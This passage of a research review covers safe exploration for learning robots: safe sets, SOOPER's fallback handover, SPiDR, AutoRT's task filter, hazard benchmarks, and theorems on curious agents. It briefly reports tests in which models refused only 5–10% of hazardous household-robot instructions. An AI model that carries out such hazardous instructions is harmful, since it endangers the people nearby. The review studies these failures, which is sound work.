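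This method needs a lot of prior knowledge. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) points out that the robot must already know how to calculate the result of a move from what it can observe. The simulated rover, for example, knew exactly which slopes it could climb.

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) combined returnability with SafeOpt's confidence bounds. The robot needs only a few starting states known to be safe, and it learns which others are safe as it goes. The paper proves that the robot eventually explores everything it can safely reach.

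### When the robot slips

Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, point out that such methods don't properly account for random movement. For example, a rover can plan a safe route and still skid off it on sand.

Their robot moves on a grid in which each square has an unknown hazard value. It knows how often its moves go wrong, and it can measure the hazard of the square it is on. Before it adds a square to its safe region, the square has to pass three tests:

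1. Immediate safety: even the upper confidence bound on its hazard value is below the limit.
2. Safe return: the robot can get back to the region it already trusts, however it slips on the way.
3. Safe arrival: every square where the robot might land while trying to get there passes the first two tests.

The return test removes any square, even a harmless one, if every way out of it might end in a crater. It then removes any square whose every exit might lead to a removed square, and repeats this step until there are none left to remove. To decide where to go next, the robot identifies uncertain squares that look useful for reaching its goal, then takes measurements at safe squares near them.

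The researchers compared this method with an earlier one that ignores slipping, but they let the earlier method check its next intended square and replan. In the grid, the robot made the move it intended only 35% of the time and otherwise slid diagonally to one side. They also tested free movement in continuous space and a simulated arm that had to push through a group of objects without tilting any too far. The objects looked identical but weighed between 0.25 and 5 kilograms.

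| Test | Method | Reached the goal | Broke the safety limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 80 trials in 8 environments | Ignores slipping | 35% | 65% |
| | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 100% | 0% |
| Continuous space, 425 trials | Ignores slipping | 41.8% | 49.8% |
| | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 70.4% | 6.8% |
| Pushing objects, 55 trials | Ignores slipping | 36.4% | 50.9% |
| | Safe Stochastic Explorer, more cautious setting | 76.4% | 0% |
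| | Safe Stochastic Explorer, less cautious setting | 81.8% | 3.6% |

The grid results are excellent, but a robot with a true violation rate of 2% or 3% could still fairly easily complete 80 trials without a violation. The method's assumptions also fit best on the grid, because the simulated slip rate exactly matched the rate used in the robot's planning. In continuous space, the researchers dropped the return test because tracking the safe region became too difficult, so the robot could get stuck. They attribute the violations there mainly to poorly chosen settings for the Gaussian process. This is a problem for real robots, because nobody can measure the hazards densely in advance to find the right settings.

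A real Franka arm also pushed Pringles cans filled with rocks and packing foam. In two arrangements, one easy and one hard, the arm reached its goal without tipping a can beyond the limit, while an arm that went straight to the goal knocked cans over. These tests show that the method can run on hardware, but two arrangements are too few to show how often it would fail.

### From a dial to a whole policy

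Certifying options one at a time can work for a dial with 100 settings or a grid with a few thousand squares, but a robot controlled by a neural network has far too many possible policies. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) instead learns how the robot moves and uses that to assess whether any given policy is safe.

ActSafe keeps a set of plausible models, meaning every description of the robot's movements that fits the data so far. As in a CMDP, it sets a budget for expected cost, and a policy counts as safe only if it stays within that budget under every plausible model. Suppose the budget is 5 and two policies both have a predicted cost of 3. The highest prediction from any plausible model is 4 for the first policy and 6 for the second, so the robot may use only the first. As the robot practises the first policy, the new data brings the models' predictions closer together for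 movements that both policies share. The highest prediction for the second policy might then fall to 4.5, which would allow the robot to use it too.

ActSafe therefore uses an intrinsic reward to reduce uncertainty as fast as possible. In its first stage, it ignores the task reward and picks the safe policy expected to pass through the situations where its model's predictions are most uncertain. After a fixed number of attempts, it stops exploring and maximises the task reward. A robot that pursued the task reward from the start might never enlarge its safe region enough to include the best policy.

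The researchers proved that, with high probability, every policy used during learning stays within the budget, and that the final policy is close to the best the robot could safely reach. But doubling the length of an attempt multiplies the number of attempts in the proof by at least 64.

On a simulated pendulum and a cart with a pole, ActSafe explored for ten attempts without breaking the safety limits. A version that relied on the average prediction instead of the worst one did break them. ActSafe earned less reward afterwards because it was more cautious.

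For robots that learn from camera images, the researchers replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks. An untrained network can't make useful predictions, so they gave the robot 200,000 steps to collect data before it had to be safe. Those steps produced less than 5% of all the data and could do no damage in simulation. After them, the robot broke the limits far less often than it did with other methods. On Leo, the walking robot at Delft, the same number of steps would have taken nearly two hours of unprotected movement, and Leo's gears lasted about five minutes. An engineer would have to collect the first data in a gentler way.

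### How SOOPER decides when to hand over

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor called SOOPER and tests it on a real robot. SOOPER needs a cautious fallback policy from the start, usually one trained in a simulator or on recorded data. The robot can then try policies that would be unsafe to follow to the end, as long as it switches to the fallback in time.

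SOOPER also keeps a set of plausible models of the robot. For each situation and action, it predicts an outcome with a margin of error, and a model is plausible if its predictions always fall within that margin. In practice, SOOPER estimates the margin from how much the predictions of an ensemble of neural networks differ.

Before each action, SOOPER estimates how much further cost the robot could face if it took that action and then followed the fallback. Finding the worst plausible model exactly would take too much computation. SOOPER instead uses its best prediction and adds a surcharge for uncertainty at every step:

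pessimistic cost = predicted cost + λ × model uncertainty

Wendl and colleagues proved that, with a large enough λ, the total is at least as high as the worst plausible model would give. The robot may take the action only if

cost so far + pessimistic remaining cost < budget

Suppose the budget is 5, the cost so far is 2, and later costs count in full. If the pessimistic estimate of the remaining cost is 2.5, the total is 4.5 and the robot carries on. If the estimate is 3.2, the total is 5.2, so the fallback takes over for the rest of the attempt.

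This simple check is enough because the robot takes an action of its own only after confirming that it could hand over immediately afterwards and still expect to stay within budget. If the next check fails, the robot hands over, which the previous check already allowed for. If the very first check fails, the fallback can, by assumption, complete the whole attempt within budget.

The check also becomes less strict as the robot learns. In the example, 1.5 of the remaining cost of 3.2 might be a margin for uncertainty. If more data reduce that margin to 0.6, the remaining cost falls to 2.3 and the total to 4.3, so the robot may take an action it previously had to refuse.

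### Curiosity inside the simulation

SOOPER's learner practises inside its own world model, where a crash does no damage. It earns the task reward plus a weighted intrinsic reward for model uncertainty. The learner can calculate this uncertainty without moving the robot, so it can look in simulation for gaps in its knowledge and then plan a real run to fill them. The handover check protects the robot during the real run. SOOPER has no separate exploration stage, so the robot works on its task and enlarges its safe region at the same time.

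A simulated attempt ends when the fallback would take over. The learner then receives a cautious estimate of the task reward the fallback would go on to collect, but no further reward for uncertainty. If handing over would yield 40 and a slightly different route would yield 60 without a handover, the rewards clearly favor the second route.

The early endings should reduce the danger that a curious robot keeps testing its safety layer. In simulation, SOOPER used its fallback less and less as training went on. Without the early endings, the learner had no signal that it was triggering the fallback and kept running up high costs. No experiment has compared how often SOOPER uses its fallback with and without curiosity.

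Designers must still choose the weight on uncertainty carefully. In a simulated cart-and-pole task, the learner failed to enlarge its safe region when the weight was too small and spent too long exploring when it was too large.

### Two theorems and four assumptions

The first theorem about SOOPER shows that, with a high probability that the designer chooses, the expected safety cost stays within the budget in every attempt.

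The second is that the robot's total shortfall in performance, compared with the best safe policy, grows more slowly than the number of attempts. If it grew with the square root of that number, 100 times as many attempts would produce ten times the total shortfall, so the average shortfall per attempt would fall to a tenth. The actual bound is somewhat worse and depends on how complicated the robot's movements are. ActSafe's performance proof covers only the final policy, so its robot might perform very badly while exploring.

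Both theorems need four assumptions:

1. Random disturbances follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and are equally strong everywhere.
2. The robot's movements, reward and cost change smoothly, and the designer knows limits on how quickly they can change.
3. The models are calibrated, so that with high probability the robot's true behaviour always lies within their margins of error.
4. The fallback policy stays within the budget under every model that is plausible at the start.

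The first seems the least worrying. In simulation, Wendl and colleagues added a different kind of random error to the commands, up to an eighth of the commands' full range in either direction, and SOOPER still stayed within its limits.

The smoothness assumption is harder to meet for robots that touch things. When a joint hits its stop or a hand hits a table, the motion changes almost instantly. Any limit on the rate of change that allows for this has to be very loose, which makes the safe region grow slowly, but if the designer picks a tighter limit, the theorem no longer applies.

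Calibration is hard to confirm in unfamiliar situations, where it matters. Separately trained networks can all make the same error about something missing from their training data, and their close agreement would then look like knowledge.

The theory also assumes that the robot never changes. The method permanently discards any model that the data rule out. If the robot's tyres wear down, the method may already have discarded the model that now describes the robot correctly.

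### A real race car

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a small remote-controlled race car that received 60 commands a second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres, and delays in its motors and the cameras that tracked its position made this harder. The penalty for a collision depended on the car's kinetic energy, so hitting a tyre at twice the speed carried four times the penalty. Leaving the arena was also penalised.

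The fallback came from a physics simulator. The researchers ran the whole experiment five times, with different random choices during training each time. By the end, the car earned about twice the fallback's reward, and its measured average cost met the safety limit throughout learning. In a second experiment, the fallback came from 25,000 recorded steps of real driving, and the car again improved while meeting its limit.

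This is among the best evidence that a robot can explore with an intrinsic reward and stay within a safety budget on real hardware. The theorem doesn't strictly cover the experiment, though. The cost jumps from zero as soon as the car touches a tyre, which breaks the smoothness assumption, and nobody has proved that the neural networks were calibrated. The car also had only one task, three stationary obstacles, and no people nearby.

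In simulation, the researchers trained each fallback policy on a robot slightly different from the one it would control. SOOPER was the only method that met the safety limits in all five tasks. In each task, it earned at least as much reward as any other method that met the limits.

### What the probability covers

If a designer chooses a 95% guarantee, the 95% is the chance that the plausible models include the true one throughout learning, not the share of attempts that will be safe. If the true model is always included, the guarantee covers every attempt. Otherwise it covers none. A company that trains 20 robots in different places could have up to a 64% chance that at least one has no valid guarantee.

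Even when the guarantee holds, it limits only the expected cost of a run. With a budget of 5, a run could still have up to a 10% chance of a cost of 50 or more. SOOPER becomes more careful as a run's cost builds up, which helps much more against many small collisions than against a single high-cost one.

Discounting weakens the guarantee further. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 60 commands a second, a collision five seconds into a run counts 5% as much as one at the start. The researchers measured safety without discounting in their experiments, so their measurements are stricter than the theorem in this respect.

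Wendl and colleagues describe stronger guarantees about particular states as an open problem. Such a guarantee would let an engineer require that a robot almost never enters a stairwell, instead of assigning a penalty to the stairwell and limiting the robot's average penalty.

### Learning without resets

The proofs for ActSafe and SOOPER assume that the robot learns in separate attempts and is reset before each one. A home robot is not reset between attempts, so what it does in one determines where it starts the next. Wendl and colleagues list learning without resets as their other main open problem.

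A guarantee that the robot can always return home would help, because nobody would need to carry it back. But Moldovan and Abbeel's largest map was only 50 by 100 squares, and Shinde and colleagues had to drop the return guarantee when they moved from a grid to continuous space. None of these methods yet proves that a robot with a neural-network policy can both stay within its budget and return home.

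A cost budget alone does not solve this problem. If the race car came to rest wedged between two tyres, it would have no kinetic energy and so add no further collision cost. This would matter little in the experiment, because the next attempt starts from a new position. Without a reset, the car would stay stuck and learn nothing more, even though it remained within its budget.

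## Can prior knowledge replace dangerous trials?

SafeOpt needs a setting that engineers already know to be safe, and SOOPER needs a cautious fallback policy before its first real run. Engineers have to obtain this knowledge without letting the robot try things at random. They can get it from a simulator, recordings of people or other robots, or large models trained on text and images.

| Source | What the robot receives | How this narrows exploration | What is missing |
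|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A policy that has already made its worst mistakes | The robot starts with behaviour that worked in the simulator | Physical effects that the simulator omits or gets wrong |
| Demonstrations and logs | Examples of movements that worked | The robot stays close to recorded behaviour | What to do after a failure that nobody recorded |
| Vision-language models | General knowledge of objects, tasks and injuries | The model proposes sensible tasks and rejects some dangerous ones | Forces, hidden weights and the limits of this particular robot |

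### Where simulators go wrong

A robot can crash thousands of times in simulation without damage before engineers copy the finished policy onto the hardware. The survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) stresses that the gap between simulation and reality consists of many smaller gaps, one for each physical effect the simulator gets wrong. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that simulators only approximate contact. Wear, backlash and heat can also make a real robot stray further from its path and hit things harder, according to *From bits to atoms* (2026).

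According to the same survey, resetting a simulated attempt doesn't show that a physical robot could recover. A simulated arm that drops a pan behind the cooker gets the pan back at the start of the next attempt, so it never learns that some dropped objects can't be retrieved.

Engineers usually try to bridge the difference between simulation and reality with domain randomisation. They train the policy in many simulators, each with a different friction, mass or motor strength, and hope that the real robot falls within that range. But the policy has to meet its cost limit only on average across the simulators. Suppose nine simulated robots each have a cost of 1 and a tenth has a cost of 31. The average is 4, which is within a limit of 5, but a real robot that behaves like the tenth will have a cost about six times the limit.

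### Penalising what the simulators disagree about

As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, proved a limit on how much worse reality can be:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + γL / (1 − γ) × average mismatch

The mismatch is the distance between where a simulator and the real robot would end up after one step. L is the most the expected future cost can change per unit of distance. With γ = 0.99, the formula multiplies the mismatch by 99L, so a small error at each step can greatly increase the total cost.

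Nobody can measure the mismatch without running the real robot. SPiDR therefore estimates it from how much the simulators disagree with each other, and trains the policy with

training cost = cost + λ × disagreement

Disagreement is the variance of the simulators' predictions of the next state, summed over every quantity in the state. For example, suppose four simulators predict that a gentle turn will change a car's heading by 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 degrees, a variance of 0.005. For a sharp turn they predict 1.4, 1.8, 2.2 and 2.6 degrees, a variance of 0.2. The car doesn't hit anything in any simulator on either turn, so ordinary training treats the two as equally safe. With λ = 10, the gentle turn has a cost of 0.05 and the sharp one a cost of 2. A budget of 5 allows 100 gentle turns or two sharp ones.

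The researchers tested SPiDR on a small remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1. The Go1's legs can hit each other if its joints move too far, so each step on which any joint went beyond 75% of its limit counted as one safety violation. All training took place in simulation. With plain domain randomisation, both robots stayed within the safety limit in simulation but greatly exceeded it in reality. With SPiDR, both stayed within it in reality. The car also did its task better, because it drove more slowly and stopped overshooting the target.

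Simpler remedies failed on the car. The researchers widened the range of throttle strengths in simulation from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but the policy still broke the limit. Training with a budget of zero reduced the real car's cost, but not enough to meet the limit.

SPiDR's guarantee requires the simulators to be fairly close to reality. If none of them includes a loose gear, they may all make the same wrong prediction. Encouragingly, when the researchers trained a simulated car without tyre forces and tested it with them, SPiDR was the only method that stayed within the limit. The designer also has to choose λ. As and colleagues recommend starting with a large value and lowering it on the real robot until the cost is close to the limit. This means the first run can be safe, but the tuning still takes real trials.

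Like a filter that blocks uncertain actions, SPiDR has a drawback for a robot that keeps learning. Its policy avoids the situations where real data would be most informative, including some that are safe. Yarden As and colleagues suggest combining their method with safe exploration on the hardware, which would bring back some of the trials that simulation was meant to replace.

The simulator can itself be learned. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains robot policies inside a world model that generates video. On one simulated benchmark, its share of attempts that were both successful and safe was 8.25 percentage points higher than the strongest alternative's. The method also had the best average results across five tasks on a real Franka arm. A learned simulator may handle effects that are hard to write as equations, but it is probably least reliable for accidents that are rare in its training videos.

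### What demonstrations protect

Recorded demonstrations give the robot movements that worked on real hardware, so they include effects that a simulator would miss. In *Find Something You Can't Do*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) used demonstrations to let a real Franka arm practise largely on its own. The arm started with a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The researchers had trained this model on 50 demonstrations of each of eight tasks, such as opening a drawer or hanging a mug on a stand.

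The arm then learned small corrections:

action = demonstrated policy's action + α × correction

The number α limits how far the arm can depart from the demonstrated policy. A second network estimates whether the correction will help, and if it predicts too little benefit, the arm carries out the original action. This greatly narrows exploration. But the network compares the actions by their chances of completing the task, not by their danger, so it could allow a rough shortcut.

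Over five runs, the average success rate rose from 55% to 71.9%. In one six-hour run, the arm made 456 attempts, and people had to rearrange the scene 30 times so that it could continue. In 21 of these cases the arm had dropped an object in an awkward position, in seven it had left objects hard to separate, and in two an object was out of reach. The demonstrations helped least just after something had gone wrong because, as Fang and colleagues explain, the training data covered most of these situations poorly.

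Their study reports no measure of force or damage, so it shows that the arm needed little help, but not how gently it practised.

### AutoRT: a language model proposes the tasks

Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024), in *AutoRT*, used large models to decide what robots should attempt in offices, kitchens and cafeterias. The system collected 77,000 attempts with 53 robots over seven months. At each stop, it worked as follows:

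1. A vision-language model described the scene and listed objects in it.
2. A language model proposed tasks, following a written "robot constitution". The rules excluded tasks involving people, animals, sharp objects or electrical equipment, anything heavier than a book, and anything that needed two arms.
3. Another call to a language model checked each task against the rules. It either rejected the task or assigned it to a human operator or one of two automatic policies.
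4. The system picked one of the remaining tasks at random.

The researchers checked 259 proposed tasks and found 31 that were unsafe or impossible for the robot. The filter rejected 17 of these, along with 28 acceptable tasks, which raised the acceptable share from 88% to 93%. The 14 unsuitable tasks it missed all came from prompts for remote-controlled tasks, which called for unusual and difficult movements. The human operators refused these tasks.

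The rules made more difference in scenes that the researchers had filled with hazards, such as sharp objects, lifelike toy animals and people. Without any rules or filter, only 18% of proposed tasks were acceptable, compared with 83% when the rules were used in both the proposal and the filter.

AutoRT also had safeguards that did not depend on language. The robots paused if the force on a joint passed a threshold, and each had a physical stop button. At least one person had to keep the robots in sight unless a barrier enclosed the work area. Staff removed unsafe objects beforehand. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can reduce the number of bad task proposals, but not that it can replace the people and force limits.

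### SENSEI: a language model judges what is interesting

AutoRT chose tasks for robots that already had policies for carrying them out. Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025), in *SENSEI*, instead used a model to shape the intrinsic reward of a robot learning from scratch in simulation. They showed GPT-4 pairs of images from earlier exploration and asked which was more interesting. A smaller network learned to score images in a way that matched these choices, and the robot's reward became

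reward = interest score + β × ensemble disagreement

The weight β is small in dull situations and larger in interesting ones. For example, the score can draw the arm to a drawer, and disagreement then encourages it to try different ways of moving the handle.

The researchers compared this with two unguided methods on a simulated desk with buttons, blocks and a drawer. When the arm sought only disagreement, it mostly stretched itself out. With random network distillation, it mostly moved around the middle of the scene and hit buttons. With guidance, it interacted more with most of the objects.

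On a real robot, guided exploration might mean less time near the joint limits that attracted the iCub, but more contact with objects. Sancaktar and colleagues suggest that it could be safer, though they did not measure forces or damage. Interesting scenes may also be dangerous. A model that rates an open drawer as more interesting than a closed one might also rate a spilled kettle above a full one, unless the prompt mentions safety.

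SENSEI also needs images to judge before it can guide exploration. The desk robot collected these images during a million steps of unguided exploration, five times as many steps as ActSafe's robot took before it had to act safely.

### Practice without an operator

Fang and colleagues' arm chose its own practice tasks with the help of GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI vision-language model. The model identified which of the eight tasks were possible in the current scene, and the system favoured those with a low recent success rate. A task with a 40% success rate gets a weight of 0.6, and one with a 90% rate gets 0.1, so the arm practises the harder task six times as often when both are possible.

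This rule would create a distraction trap if the list included an impossible task, because that task's weight would stay at 1 forever. Fang and colleagues avoided this by fixing the list in advance and including only tasks the arm could already do at least sometimes. The arm could therefore choose what to practise but not discover a new kind of activity.

*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gave language models more freedom. Coding agents (language models that write and run programs) designed and tested ways to improve the policies of robot arms at eight stations, each with two arms. Some agents reached a 99% success rate on tasks such as inserting pins and cutting a zip tie, with up to eight tries allowed per attempt. The agents could rewrite the training code, use the internet and run commands without asking permission.

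Agents and people together set limits on the arms' positions and movements before the unattended work began, and the agents could not change them afterward. Any violation ended the attempt. The grippers also had a maximum force, so a misaligned pin made the gripper stall instead of breaking something. The researchers call this essential because nobody was there to step in. In this system, knowledge from language models improved the learning, while ordinary limits on force and movement protected the hardware.

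ENPIRE also shows why success in simulation is weak evidence. All three coding agents tested solved a block-pushing task in a simulator, but two failed on the real robots, where friction and movement varied between trials.

### What models know about injuries

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tested whether large models understand physical danger. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first ASIMOV benchmark and a way to generate safety rules from examples and amend them automatically. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues presented ASIMOV-2.0, which has 319 written scenarios, 287 generated videos, and 164 images paired with a robot's physical limits. They based the scenarios on hospital injury reports and the limits on industrial safety standards.

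| Test | Result in September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Identify the likely injury from a written scenario | 92.3% correct on average for three leading models |
| Judge how an action changes the risk | 74% correct for top models |
| Judge how severe the injury could be after the action | 66% correct for top models |
| Find the last moment to prevent an injury in a video | Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average |
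| Point only to objects or places that respect the robot's limits | 38.6% to 75% of answers broke a limit, depending on the model |

The models did best at describing danger and worst at applying a particular robot's limits to what they saw. In one example, the robot had a simple clamp that could not hold an object if its weight was off-centre. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all chose an unsafe place to grip. An image may not show where an object's weight lies, and general knowledge about people's hands doesn't transfer easily to a clamp.

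This weakness may be fixable. Jindal and colleagues trained a robotics model on 200 more examples of images and limits, and it then broke fewer limits than any of the major models. Newer models may also do much better than those of 2025. *ARC* (2026) reports that Google added another test, ASIMOV-Agentic, when it released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. *ARC* cautions that passing such a test does not establish what a particular robot can safely do at a particular site.

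GPT-5.6 Terra is also too slow to react when a robot's arm slips, so it can reject a task in advance but a faster system has to handle the slip. It took about four seconds to choose a task in Fang and colleagues' tests. An arm moving at 0.84 metres per second, the chest-impact limit for a 5-kilogram arm, travels 63 centimetres in 0.75 seconds.

Recognising a hazard also doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse to create one. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes a 2024 test of simulated household robots in which models refused only 5% to 10% of hazardous instructions. In another test, from 2025, even models that perceived hazards well refused almost no hazardous instructions.

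*Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* reports that scores comparing images with written descriptions of danger improved safety but did not anticipate danger. *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (2026) concludes that one such score measures the set of captions it uses rather than the hazard.

### Would knowledge of common hazards be enough?

A robot that stays away from knives, medicines, hot pans and staircases could avoid many serious injuries without predicting contact forces. Jindal and colleagues cite figures from the United States, where most preventable deaths happen at home, and falls, poisoning, burns, choking and drowning are the leading causes. This is a good argument for giving every exploring robot rules against approaching these hazards.

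The argument is less convincing for damage to the robot. Hospital reports don't cover which combination of shoulder angles will snap an iCub's cable, and that limit differs between robots. The argument also assumes that robots will hurt people in the same ways people hurt themselves. A learning robot may find unusual ways to use a harmless object, and it has most to learn from situations its demonstrations and simulator didn't cover.

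Guidance can also increase the number of trials. AutoRT's filter reduced the unsuitable tasks in the sample from 31 to 14. If a company responded by running three times as many robots without adding operators, 42 unsuitable tasks would get through, more than the original 31.

Better evidence would come from comparing robots with and without guidance in the same rooms, under the same force limits. Researchers would count injuries, breakages, excessive forces and human rescues, both per hour and in total, and would include objects and rooms that the model had not encountered. Serious accidents are rare, so the trials would have to be long. If no accident happens in n independent attempts, the true rate is below roughly 3/n, with 95% confidence. For a fleet that made 77,000 attempts, as many as AutoRT's, without a serious accident, that limit is about one in 26,000. At 100 attempts a day, a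 rate just below the limit could still mean more than one serious accident per robot each year.

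## Can any learner explore everything and survive?

Even a tiny risk of irreparable damage adds up if a robot takes it often enough. If each new kind of action has a 0.1% chance of destroying the robot, its chance of surviving the first thousand is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. After 5,000 new kinds of action the chance is below 1%, and it approaches zero if the robot keeps trying new ones forever.

A robot could explore forever and still have a good chance of surviving, but only if the risk of each new action shrinks fast enough. The table compares three cases, where n is 1 for the first new action, 2 for the second, and so on.

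| Risk of the nth new action | Survives 1,000 | Survives 1,000,000 | Survives forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 37% | Almost 0% | 0% |
| 0.001/n | 99.3% | 98.6% | 0% |
| 0.001/n² | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

If no single action is certain to be fatal, the robot has some chance of surviving forever if and only if the risks of all its actions add up to a finite number. In the last row, they add up to about 0.0016. In the middle row, the sum grows without limit, but so slowly that the robot would have to try more than 10³⁰⁰ new actions before its chance of survival fell to one half.

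The risk of exploring doesn't shrink by itself, because the thousandth new action may be as dangerous as the first. The robot has to predict which new actions are dangerous, and sometimes it has no information to base a prediction on. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Since nothing distinguishes them beforehand, any learner has to guess, and it can't undo a wrong guess.

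### A forgiving definition of success

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined a goal that allows for early mistakes. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable world,

V*(history so far) − V(history so far) → 0, with probability 1

V is the agent's expected discounted return from now on, scaled between 0 and 1. V* is the highest value any policy could achieve from the same position. A world is computable if a program could calculate the probabilities of everything that happens in it. Computable worlds include ones that change over time. Nobody resets the agent.

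Weak asymptotic optimality requires only the average gap to shrink to zero. Suppose one lever pays out two thirds of the time and another one third. The strong version requires the probability of choosing the better lever on each step to approach 1 over time. Under the weak version, the agent can keep testing the worse lever, as long as the share of its time spent on these tests shrinks to zero.

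Both versions compare the agent only with what is possible from its current position. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent stuck in Hell therefore counts as a success. Similarly, a robot at the bottom of a lift shaft is behaving optimally if no action could get it out.

At least in theory, some agents meet even the strong version. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes one, Inq, which is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more.

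### The curiosity theorem

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that even this forgiving goal is ruinous in a dangerous world. If an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then any given event, such as the robot's destruction, will with probability 1 either happen or become inaccessible.

An event is accessible if the robot keeps encountering, forever, a recognisable situation in which a fixed plan would have at least some fixed probability ε of causing the event within a set number of steps. A robot that passes a staircase every day always has a way to destroy itself, but it may no longer have one if its wheels fall off.

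Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" when it can no longer bring about its own destruction, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of ability to reach that point. They admit that the word doesn't suit a chess program. It also doesn't suit a robot that works perfectly in a padded room with nothing to fall off, though that robot meets the definition.

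The theorem covers any event, so it doesn't depend on a particular definition of destruction. Destruction could mean that all future rewards are zero, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes.

The theorem also needs a "No Heaven" assumption, that the agent's value in the real world does not keep coming arbitrarily close to the maximum of 1. The agent can still receive perfect reward at some moments, because value measures its longer-term prospects. This assumption seems safe for any physical robot.

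### Why the agent has to try everything

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a robot has driven down the stairs nine times and never does so again, although it passes them every day. Imagine a second world identical to the real one until the tenth descent, after which every reward is perfect. The robot's experience so far fits both worlds equally well.

In the second world, the best possible value at the top of the stairs is 1. Under the No Heaven assumption, the robot's value stays below 1 by at least a fixed amount, so the robot is not asymptotically optimal there. An asymptotically optimal robot must succeed in every computable world, so it has to go down a tenth time. By the same argument, it then has to go down an eleventh time, and so on forever.

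If each descent has at least a 1% chance of destroying the robot, the sum of these chances grows without limit as the descents continue, so one descent will eventually destroy it. Cohen and colleagues proved a similar result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, about dangers that are available in a lasting share of the agent's time.

An agent can avoid this by leaving some possibilities unexplored. AIXI, the idealised learner that considers every computable world, is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues show how this happens in a simplified version with two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that it will never give a reward.

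At the start, trying the second action once is worth at least 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets no reward, the probability that the action will never give one rises to about 99%. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent takes the certain 0.5 forever. It may miss a large reward, but Cohen and colleagues call this kind of behaviour reasonable. As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and he was sensible not to test it.

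### Does valuing knowledge protect a learner?

A destroyed robot can't keep learning, so an agent that values only knowledge seems to have a reason to survive. Laurent Orseau introduced such an agent in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*. Its only goal is to explore its world as well as possible.

One early type of knowledge-seeking agent maximised the entropy of its observations and so fell into the distraction trap. *AIXIjs* (2017) shows this with a noise source in a grid. In *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) avoided this by rewarding information gain instead. They report that their agent also avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps.

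This protection works only if the agent's model predicts the trap. Inq explores by seeking information in the same way, yet the curiosity theorem applies to it.

The robot's choice also depends on how far ahead it plans. Suppose that jumping off a ledge would give 1 bit of information and end the robot's learning, while safe exploration gives 0.1 bits per step. If the robot plans only five steps ahead, safe exploration gives 0.5 bits, so it jumps. If it plans 20 steps ahead, safe exploration gives 2 bits, so it stays on the ledge.

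Even a patient agent may only postpone the danger. Suppose two untried actions would each give 1 bit, but one of them has a 10% chance of ending all further learning. Trying the dangerous one first gives 1.9 bits on average, and trying it last gives 2. The agent therefore takes the safe action first, then the dangerous one, because by then it has no further learning to lose. A robot might never reach that point in a world with enough safe things to learn, but it could if confined to one laboratory.

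Ring and Orseau are more hopeful in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, which considers agents whose own program is part of the world and can be damaged. They argue, without a full proof, that a knowledge-seeking agent would try to survive in order to keep learning, and that the threat of death would make it "more timorous". An agent that values only survival, by contrast, explores too little. If an action deletes its program for a single step, the agent eventually stops trying that action and never discovers whether it later becomes harmless.

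### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Children also have to learn in a world where some mistakes are fatal. Cohen and colleagues observe that parents spend years keeping a child's surroundings nearly safe to explore, so that a mistake might break the child's arm but not their neck.

Their agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor, which could be a person or an existing safe program. At each step, Mentee either takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs or lets the mentor choose. It is more likely to hand over control the more information it expects to gain from watching the mentor over periods of various lengths.

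The researchers proved two results:

1. The probability of handing over control tends to zero.
2. Mentee's value eventually at least matches the mentor's, and may exceed it.

The first result holds because Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty. If it starts with 40 bits, for example, it can't go on forever expecting to gain another bit. The second holds because Mentee's predictions of the mentor's behaviour become accurate, so it would notice if copying the mentor would earn more reward than its own plan. Both results require Mentee to give little weight to rewards far in the future.

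Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a grid of 100 squares, where each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor avoided every trap but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than the mentor or any of three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps. However, the mentor knew where all the traps were, and a person supervising a robot in an unfamiliar building would not.

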